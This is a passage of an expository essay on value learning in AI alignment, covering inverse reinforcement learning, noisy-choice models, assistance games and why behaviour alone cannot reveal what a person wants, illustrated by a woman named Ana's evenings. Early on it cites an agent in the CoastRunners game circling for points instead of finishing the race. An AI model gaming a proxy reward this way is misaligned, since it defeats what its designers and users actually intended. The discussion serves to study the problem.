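# Value learning and the contingent, conflicting desires of individuals

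## What value learning assumes about a person's desires

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices, statements and ratings, and act accordingly. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people would want. Researchers turned to value learning largely because designers can easily make mistakes when they write down the goal themselves.

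Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In a modern case, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and it drove in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race. More careful wording might have saved Midas, but Gabriel also worries that a goal that is almost right can still have an optimum that is disastrous by the standard of what people really wanted.

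Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so designers can hope to find the goal that way too. Many developers already do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's responses and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rank highly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a partial encoding of human values.

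The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a far more demanding version in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). Ambitious value learning uses human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function (roughly, a score for every outcome) that an AI system can safely maximise. A system that only imitates people can at best match them, whereas Shah's hypothetical system would do better for people than they could do for themselves. It therefore needs to know what they care about and where their behaviour falls short of it.

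Shah offers this only as a possible answer to the question of how to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system. Designers may therefore assume unlimited computing power and data. They may even imagine placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life, and watching what the person does. Shah doubts that the scheme works even under these assumptions, and introduced it to argue that it is probably the wrong aim.

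### Ana's evenings

Ana has five free evenings a week. She spends two writing a novel and three scrolling on her phone. She says she wants to write, a desire that came from a teacher's chance remark. Her partner wants her company.

Suppose that an AI system is to help Ana with her evenings. Her desire to write is contingent, because she would not have it if a teacher had not said something that prompted it. She also has an inner conflict, since on most evenings she is drawn to her phone but does not describe this as what she wants. Writing also puts her in conflict with her partner, because it takes up evenings they could spend together. Desires like these are common, so a value learning scheme that cannot handle Ana's will fail for many people.

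The contingency of a person's desires is a problem even for a designer with unlimited data. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's post, objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so observing someone in many simulated lives doesn't seem to yield one complete and consistent utility function. In a simulation without the teacher's remark, Ana may never write. Shah suggested starting with the person as they are now, including their real memories, and simulating only from that point. This does not fully help, since the arguments Ana happens to hear next year may change what she wants. Shah granted that if different experiences lead to different values, there is good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

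### Desires, preferences, utilities and rewards

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or the way a thought keeps drawing one's attention.

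The dispute matters for anyone who wants to learn people's desires by watching them. If desires are dispositions to act, what Ana does in the evenings is good evidence of her desires, but imperfect, because a stronger desire can keep a person from acting on a weaker one. If desires are dispositions to feel pleasure, an observer would need to know how she feels after an evening on the phone.

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "prefers", which relates two items, from "is desired", which evaluates a single item. Ana can simultaneously want to write, scroll and see her partner without ever having ranked the three.

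A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a consistent ranking of those outcomes and of gambles over them. A reward function gives the numerical score that a reinforcement learning system maximises, and designers often use one as a stand-in for a person's utility function. Shah treats the two as interchangeable if both can depend on the whole history of events, although in practice rewards usually depend only on the current state.

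*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) represents a person's terminal goals, the things they want for their own sake, with a reward function *r* that gives each state a number. Reward learning estimates *r*, but common methods mistakenly give high reward to states that people like only because of what they expect to follow. If Ana shows approval whenever she opens her laptop to write, such a method may give the open laptop a high reward, whether or not she writes anything.

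### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Not every set of preferences yields a utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a set of preferences yields one if it satisfies four axioms about lotteries, which are gambles that deliver each of several outcomes with a known probability.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
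- Transitivity: a person who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, also ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if a person prefers N to M and M to L, some gamble between N and L is exactly as good to that person as M.
- Independence: a person who prefers L to M keeps that preference when both come mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

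The proof includes a method for assigning the numbers. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Every other outcome gets the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a *p* chance of the best outcome and a 1 − *p* chance of the worst.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why gambles matter. Two walkers face a 60% chance of rain. Both most prefer to be dry with free hands, then to carry an umbrella, then to get wet. The first gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for her, which is less than 5, so she takes it. The second gives them utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 for him, which is more than 4, so he goes without.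 If each walker's worst outcome is set to 0 and best to 1, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 1/2 for her and 1/3 for him. A system that had learned only the order of their preferences could not advise either of them on whether to take the umbrella.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem for people who satisfy the axioms, and the evidence that real people do is discouraging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices. Completeness looks doubtful when someone has to say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity can fail even when someone is choosing Christmas ornaments. Suppose a buyer compares three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball,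 and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and finds the other balls in each pair of boxes equally attractive. No assignment of numbers can represent these circular preferences.

Defenders of the axioms usually reply that the axioms describe how a rational person would choose. Their best-known argument is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer. The argument depends on her paying each time regardless of her earlier trades, which philosophers dispute. Even if it succeeds, it gives Ana a reason to make her preferences consistent but is no evidence that they already are.

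Even when a person satisfies the axioms, being representable by a utility function is different from having one, as several philosophers have pointed out. The same person can also be represented as having suitably odd beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one description over the other.

### Coherence, recovery and ratification

Value learning schemes draw on three separate assumptions about a person, which can fail separately.

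One assumption of value learning is that a person's desires are coherent, meaning they produce preferences consistent enough for a single utility function to represent. Some deny this because people contradict themselves. Shah replies that in principle one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does. The reply seems correct but of limited use, since the ranking is what a value learner was supposed to find out. One commenter also objected that nobody knows how to specify the standard for "best".

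Another assumption is that behaviour is enough to recover the function. Even if Ana's preferences are perfectly coherent, her three evenings on the phone could mean that she prefers scrolling, or that she prefers writing and is bad at putting the phone down. An observer can't choose between these readings without some view of the mistakes she makes.

Value learning also assumes that the result is ratifiable, meaning that the person would, after examining it, accept it as a statement of what they want. (Decision theory uses the word in another sense.) A system might find a function that fits Ana's choices perfectly, weighting her phone over her novel by three to two, and she might respond that this is exactly what she is trying to change.

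Ambitious value learning needs a single function to maximise. The person's behaviour has to reveal that function, and it has to be right by the person's own standards, because a powerful system will pursue it well beyond anything the person has tried. Imitation requires much less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, and some researchers use it only for copying an expert at a task such as moving a robotic arm. Any function that reproduces the movements will do, whether or not it captures what the expert values in life.

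Learning from human feedback falls in between. It relies on people's judgements fitting a single score and being good evidence of what they want, but developers do not normally show raters the finished reward model and ask whether they endorse it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that this method, inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning all assume that human preferences form a single objective whose authority does not change over time. The change in Ana after the teacher's remark is a small counterexample.

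Keeping the system uncertain among many utility functions does not remove the demand for coherence, though designers sometimes hope it will. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* explains that once the system has taken in all the evidence it can get, it maximises the average of the remaining functions, which is again a single function. Uncertainty may still be useful for other reasons.

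Other schemes rely more on ratification and less on behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would have a superintelligent system act on what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to deliberate. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), Yudkowsky thought people's present wishes were too confused and inconsistent to follow. His proposal therefore doesn't require desires to be coherent now, but it assumes they would become coherent if people improved in these ways. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to any coherent endpoint.

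In the exchange with Shah, Dai suggested a more modest approach in which the system would first learn how people want to live while they work out what they want, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function only from people living that way. Shah observed that this allows that people may be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. Dai agreed that people are almost certainly mistaken about that too.

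### Six things a system could aim at

"What Ana wants" can mean several things, and Gabriel distinguishes six targets for an AI system that serves one person. The right-hand column shows how each applies to Ana.

| Target | What the system does | With Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Told to block her phone after dinner, it blocks emergency calls as well |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | It blocks the feeds and lets the calls through |
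| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour reveals she prefers | It finds her more to scroll through |
| Informed preferences or desires | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It protects her writing time, if she would still choose to write |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It looks after her sleep, health and friendships |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | It also considers what she owes her partner |

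Value learning in the narrow sense aims at revealed preferences, and Gabriel's objections to that target are the most extensive. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. People rarely face emergencies, so their choices give little information about what they would want in one. People also prefer things that harm themselves or others. Preferences adapt too, and Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and so want less.

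A system could instead learn informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. This corrects errors that come from ignorance or poor reasoning, but it means the system can no longer learn from observed desires alone. A well-informed and clear-headed person can also still want to hurt someone. Aiming at a person's well-being deals better with desires to harm oneself, but stealing may be in a person's interest even though they aren't entitled to steal.

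Gabriel favours values, expressed as principles that can combine a person's own direction with limits on what the system may do for them. This raises the questions of which principles to use and who should choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way of choosing that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than first trying to identify the true moral theory.

### What alignment papers take for granted

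Six years later, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked what researchers had been assuming. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which values are a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

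Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat them as measurable. Preferences are used as a proxy for values in 82%, and principles are used as the basis in 9%. The technical method includes utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, in 87%. Some 53% treat values as static, and 91% do not specify a group of people whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues are an exception. In their paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, they acknowledge that the preferences are those of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

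Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between annotators overall, but their figures for the separate questions average closer to 70%. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper equates values with preferences and 84% on utility maximisation, but only 51% on whether it treats values as static, so the 53% figure is little more than a rough impression.

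The sample is also skewed towards papers that use human feedback, since papers that cite work on the method tend to use it. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into the method, but they still count this against the field, drawing on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 critique of preferentism, the view that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of one or more people. The review is therefore good evidence that coherence and recovery from choices are standard assumptions in this large branch of alignment research. It doesn't measure ratifiability, because none of the 13 questions is about whether people would accept what a system had learned about them.

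## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would let it behave well in some domain. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using much the same mathematics.

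### From behaviour to a reward function

The method needs a description of the environment, which lists the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also needs the person's policy, the action they take in each state. In the simplest version, the output is a reward function that gives each state a number.

Ng and Russell assumed that the person's policy is optimal. This lets an observer test any candidate reward function:

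1. Work out the value of every state, which is the total reward the person can expect from then on if they keep to their policy. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ.
2. In each state, compare the person's action with every alternative. On average, it must lead to next states of at least as high a value.
3. Keep the candidate if it passes in every state.

Songhwai Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the test as

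Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where a₁ is the person's action in state s, a is any other action, V is the value, and the sums run over the possible next states s′.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes the test, because every state then has a value of zero and the test becomes 0 ≥ 0. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the intuition that someone with nothing to gain or lose may behave in any way, including the way the observer saw. Many other functions pass too. If Ana scrolled every evening, her behaviour would fit a reward of 1 for scrolling and 0 for writing, and it would fit 100 for scrolling and 99 for writing equally well.

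Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaker. Among the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour, it picks one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero. But the preference for wide margins comes from the designer, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports it.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Take any reward r and any function h that gives each state a number, and define

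r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The added terms cancel out over time, so r and r_h lead to the same choices as long as actions keep having the same effects. If the effects change, they can lead to different choices. A self-driving car trained in a city might learn a reward function that reproduces city driving perfectly but makes it drive badly in the countryside. Similarly, a reward for each evening at the keyboard and a reward for a finished novel could both explain why Ana writes. Once a system can write the chapters for her, the first reward would still favour her writing them herself, while the second could favour leaving them to the system.

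In theory, an observer can remove this ambiguity by watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that this determines the reward function up to a constant. Inverse reinforcement learning already works well on narrow tasks. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. Planning routes is easier than the task Ana's assistant faces, however, because people on the road are usually trying to get somewhere.

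### The noisy-choice model

People make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfect choices has to explain each mistake as something the person wanted. From 2007 onwards, researchers mostly replaced that assumption with a model of noisy choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person takes action a is proportional to exp(β × V(a)), where V(a) is the action's value to them:

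P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more consistently. Whenever β is above 0, they make large mistakes less often than small ones.

For two actions, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

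V(a) − V(b) = (1/β) × ln(P(a) / P(b)).

Ana scrolls on three evenings out of five and writes on the other two. With β = 1, this implies that scrolling is worth ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more to her than writing. A single week is too little evidence, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −1.4 to 2.2. Suppose she keeps to the same proportions for years, so that sampling error no longer matters.

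The size of β affects only the unit in which Ana's utilities are measured, which is arbitrary for a utility function anyway. Scrolling is worth 0.20 more than writing if β = 2, and 0.81 more if β = 0.5. But if β is negative, the order reverses. With β = −1, Ana tends to choose what is worse for her, and we would infer from the same evenings that writing is worth 0.41 more than scrolling. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is not negative, but they cannot confirm that assumption from her evenings.

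The model also assumes that her mistakes are random. But the same record is consistent with Ana wanting only to write and lapsing on 60% of evenings because her phone is within reach. Her lapses then wouldn't depend on how much she loses by scrolling, so writing could be worth any amount more to her than scrolling. Watching her for another ten years would let an observer estimate the 60% more precisely, but not decide between the two accounts.

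Developers who train language models from human comparisons use a closely related formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β = 1. If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, A's score is ln(3) ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the raters' actual choices.

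The formula builds in coherence. If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the odds multiply to nine to one, so the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Suppose they in fact prefer C to A three times out of four, like the stamp collector with circular preferences. The best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict a coin toss for every pair. It then represents raters with strong, circular preferences as indifferent. (Developers usually also pool comparisons from many raters, which adds conflicts between people.)

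### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch a person, learn their reward function and then act on it. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will want coffee itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the goal of maximising the person's reward. The deeper flaw is that the method assumes the person acts as if the robot were not there. Someone making coffee as fast as possible teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, explains the steps and shows it where the spare beans are, and the robot would learn better if it could ask questions.

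The alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ determines the reward. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, without either behaviour being programmed in.

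In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human considered only the value of their own two items, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ lies somewhere above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

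Finding the best strategies for such games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it exponentially and removed the requirement that the human be rational. A designer can use another model of how people choose, but must use some model, because without one the robot can't learn anything from a person's actions.

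*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much depends on that model. A human and a robot take turns stacking blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. At one point, a person who wants shape A can usefully place a block only at the side, while a person who wants shape B can do equally well by placing it at the side or on top. If the robot starts with a 1/4 probability for A and assumes that the human ignores it, a block at the side raises this probability to only 0.4, since people who want B would also put a block there half the time. A block on top would rule A out. The robot therefore builds B whatever the human does. The same happens whenever its initial probability for A is below 1/3, even if it assumes a more rational human.

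A robot that treats actions as messages can avoid this. It infers that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, where the meaning is clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this resolves all uncertainty in one step for a class of games in which people can match actions to goals unambiguously. Other researchers have objected that such a robot is more easily misled when people aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least gives people more control over the outcome. That seems right for someone placing blocks in front of a robot, but it is less reassuring for Ana, who isn't trying to tell the system anything when she picks up her phone.

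A system that is uncertain about the reward still cannot tell from Ana's behaviour which of the two accounts of her is right. Suppose it gives equal probability to an Ana who prefers scrolling by 0.41 and an Ana who wants to write but lapses. Both would scroll on 60% of evenings, so watching her leaves the probabilities at 50–50. Uncertainty is still better than confidence in the wrong account, because it gives the system a reason to ask her. The conclusions it can draw from her answer depend on further assumptions.

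### Behaviour as a planner combined with a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem with Ana into a general argument. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The person's policy is p(R). They assume, in the observer's favour, that it already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It still has to work out which p and R produced that policy.

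Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that would turn that reward function into that policy, such as one that produces the policy whatever the reward. A result by Everitt and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. A system's regret is the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function that it can't rule out.

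Five of the pairs that fit Ana's evenings are enough to show the problem.

| What Ana wants | How she acts on it | What a system that accepted this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling, by 0.41 | Noisy choice with β = 1 | Find her more to scroll through |
| Only writing | Lapses on 60% of evenings | Keep her phone out of reach |
| Writing, by 0.41 | Noisy choice with β = −1 | Help her write |
| Whatever she in fact does each evening | Always chooses perfectly | Leave her evenings exactly as they are |
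| Nothing | Acts as she does whatever the reward | Anything at all |

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work for inferring a utility function from behaviour. Each hypothesis pairs a utility function with a way of choosing actions, and they measure the pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

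1. Anyone who has a program for a pair can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, meaning one that fits perfectly and explains nothing. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
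3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
4. Take the pair that a sensible observer would choose and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly longer. Simplicity therefore can't separate what someone wants from its exact opposite.
5. The sensible pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record exactly how and how far the person falls short of what they want. It has to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

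A preference for simplicity would therefore lead a system towards the bottom two rows of the table. The proof covers the degenerate and negated pairs, provided the programming language is reasonable. This condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the right answer has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the last step. Proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible pair, which would already solve most of the problem. They reach the same conclusion for measures of simplicity that count running time.

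An observer can reduce the ambiguity that troubled Ng and Russell by watching a person in more environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every environment. They compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. They argue that a system needs normative assumptions, that is, assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from any amount of observation.

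Researchers can make progress when they have good reason to assume either what people want or what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game, inferred from their serves what they believe about their chances, and concluded that distorted beliefs make them serve less well than they could. The assumption about what players want is very safe in professional tennis, but what Ana wants from her evenings is in dispute.

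### Assumptions about error, speech and shared psychology

When Armstrong posted a short version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. The negated reward function implies that he wanted to stab himself, so the reader argued that this one example was enough to reject it. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But a vast number remain, many simpler than the right one, and he thought that supplying enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand.

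The reader was not convinced, and his doubt is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a system needs some assumptions beyond simplicity, but not that it needs many. Armstrong said in the same discussion that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, and he and Mindermann hope in the paper that a few assumptions plus enough data will do. The disagreement is about how many assumptions are needed and whether anyone can state them precisely.

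One possible assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. For most people, this excludes the negated pairs, along with planners that ignore rewards. But Ana has two options each evening, so she would write half the time by chance, and she writes on only 40% of evenings. If she wants to write, she does worse than chance. The assumption therefore rules out her own account of herself as well as the absurd readings of the man with the knife. A designer could add the assumption that late-evening phone use is usually a lapse. This would favour the conclusion that Ana wants to write, but it would misread people who enjoy an hour on their phone.

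A more ambitious plan is to have the system learn people's typical errors from data. One version starts with a planner close to noisy choice and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising, though it too relies on an assumption, that the true planner is close to noisy choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that the researchers who tested this kind of learning reported significant practical difficulties.

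Ana's statement that she wants to write is valuable evidence, but speech is also behaviour, so a system needs a model of how people's statements relate to their desires. Suppose the system starts at 50–50 between the two accounts and assumes that Ana would say she wants to write 90% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if she preferred scrolling. Her statement then raises the probability that she wants to write to 90%. But if people like to sound ambitious, so that Ana would claim to want to write 60% of the time even if she preferred scrolling, the same statement raises the probability to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

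Armstrong and Mindermann also urge caution about speech because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. What Ana says may likewise depend on who asks her and how. Even so, most people would trust her statement over a tally of her evenings, and a system that disregarded it would ignore the best evidence it has. The argument shows only that the system needs some other source of information to judge how reliable her speech is.

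People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, which seems to conflict with an impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the result applies to people as well. If people succeed, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. This is the most hopeful reply, because it suggests that the necessary assumptions exist and that a system could acquire them from people. However, the assumptions may not be widely shared. As one LessWrong reader remarked, people mostly read each other well within groups of similar people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An assistant that learned from Americans and one that learned from Indians might therefore disagree about Ana, even if both had learned perfectly.

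A system could also examine how a person reaches decisions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls while playing poker with Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. Both explanations fit her call, but they give her opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are poor. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Some philosophers would add that there may be no single fact about what a person wants.

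### Behaviour models that are slightly wrong

If every inference relies on a model of how people choose, a designer needs to know how accurate the model has to be. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, so any usable model will be wrong somewhere. Standard models assume that people choose perfectly or with some form of noise. They usually also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although much evidence contradicts both assumptions.

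*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide class of behaviour models cannot guarantee sound inference if the observed policy differs at all, however slightly, from what the model predicts. The same is true if the model has any error in the discount factor or the effects of actions.

Ana's novel shows how errors grow. Suppose it will take her another 50 weeks and its whole value to her comes at the end. If she discounts the future by 1% a week, the finished novel is worth about 60% of its full value to her today. A system that assumes 5% a week will calculate about 8%. To explain the same willingness to write, the system would have to conclude that she values the finished novel nearly eight times as much as she does.

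A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose that on two of Ana's three phone evenings, her neighbours were too noisy for her to write. She then had a real choice on only three evenings, and wrote on two of them. With β = 1, those choices imply that writing is worth ln(2) ≈ 0.69 more to her than scrolling, whereas the system had calculated that scrolling was worth 0.41 more. Even if its model of noisy choice is exactly right, the system gets her ranking backwards because it did not know about the neighbours.

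The theorems describe what can go wrong in the worst case, and don't show that inference usually goes wrong. Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias and confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors about the reward, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main ways to improve a model, by adding known human biases by hand or by learning the model from data. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on inferring rewards from people with limited rationality. Designers can expect better models to help, but they don't yet know how good a model must be before it is safe to act on.

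### People who are still learning what they like

Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the system is watching. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's behaviour. In its model, the person learns about a true reward function by acting and receiving rewards, and the observer sees only the actions.

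In the first case, the observer knows only that the person's average reward approaches that of the best choice over time. The observer can learn the person's best option by guessing at each step that it is whatever the person did last. The total loss from wrong guesses is at most slightly more than the total loss from the person's own mistakes.

It is impossible in general to learn from a person's behaviour how they value the options they don't choose. The proof uses someone who takes the same action every time. Suppose Ana can write, scroll or see her partner, and she writes every evening. She may value all three equally at 1/3, or value writing at 1 and the others at 0. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them. The total error then grows in proportion to the number of evenings.

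The observer can do better if the person chooses noisily with a known β and the person's estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can then count how often the person takes each action and use logarithms to convert the frequencies into rewards, as in the calculation that gave 0.41 for Ana. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns at a typical rate, the total error grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires the person to have tried every option, and it is weaker when they rarely choose some of them. The paper leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible for predicting the person's choice probabilities.

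Occasional mistakes make a person's preferences easier to infer, because sometimes picking the second-best option reveals how close it comes to the favourite, which always choosing the best would not. Mistakes help in this way only if they follow the noisy-choice model. If Ana lapses whenever her phone is within reach, her mistakes do not follow it, and the method would converge on the wrong answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a poor description of people's limited rationality and leave better ones to future work.

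### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect record of behaviour covers only the situations a person has been in. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Few people have had occasion to show this preference, yet anyone can confidently attribute it to a stranger. Statistical methods can fill some of the gaps, as when a music service predicts that a listener will like a new band. They are much less useful for predicting what people think of unprecedented events, which a powerful system would need to know.

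De Font-Reaulx argues that people make such predictions by reasoning from some values to others. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she believes it will help her avoid the flu. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might assign a high reward to being vaccinated. A utility function can represent that she values both outcomes, but not that she values one because of the other, so a system that learns only the function can't work out what else she would do to stay healthy.

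The proposal is to represent these connections explicitly. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

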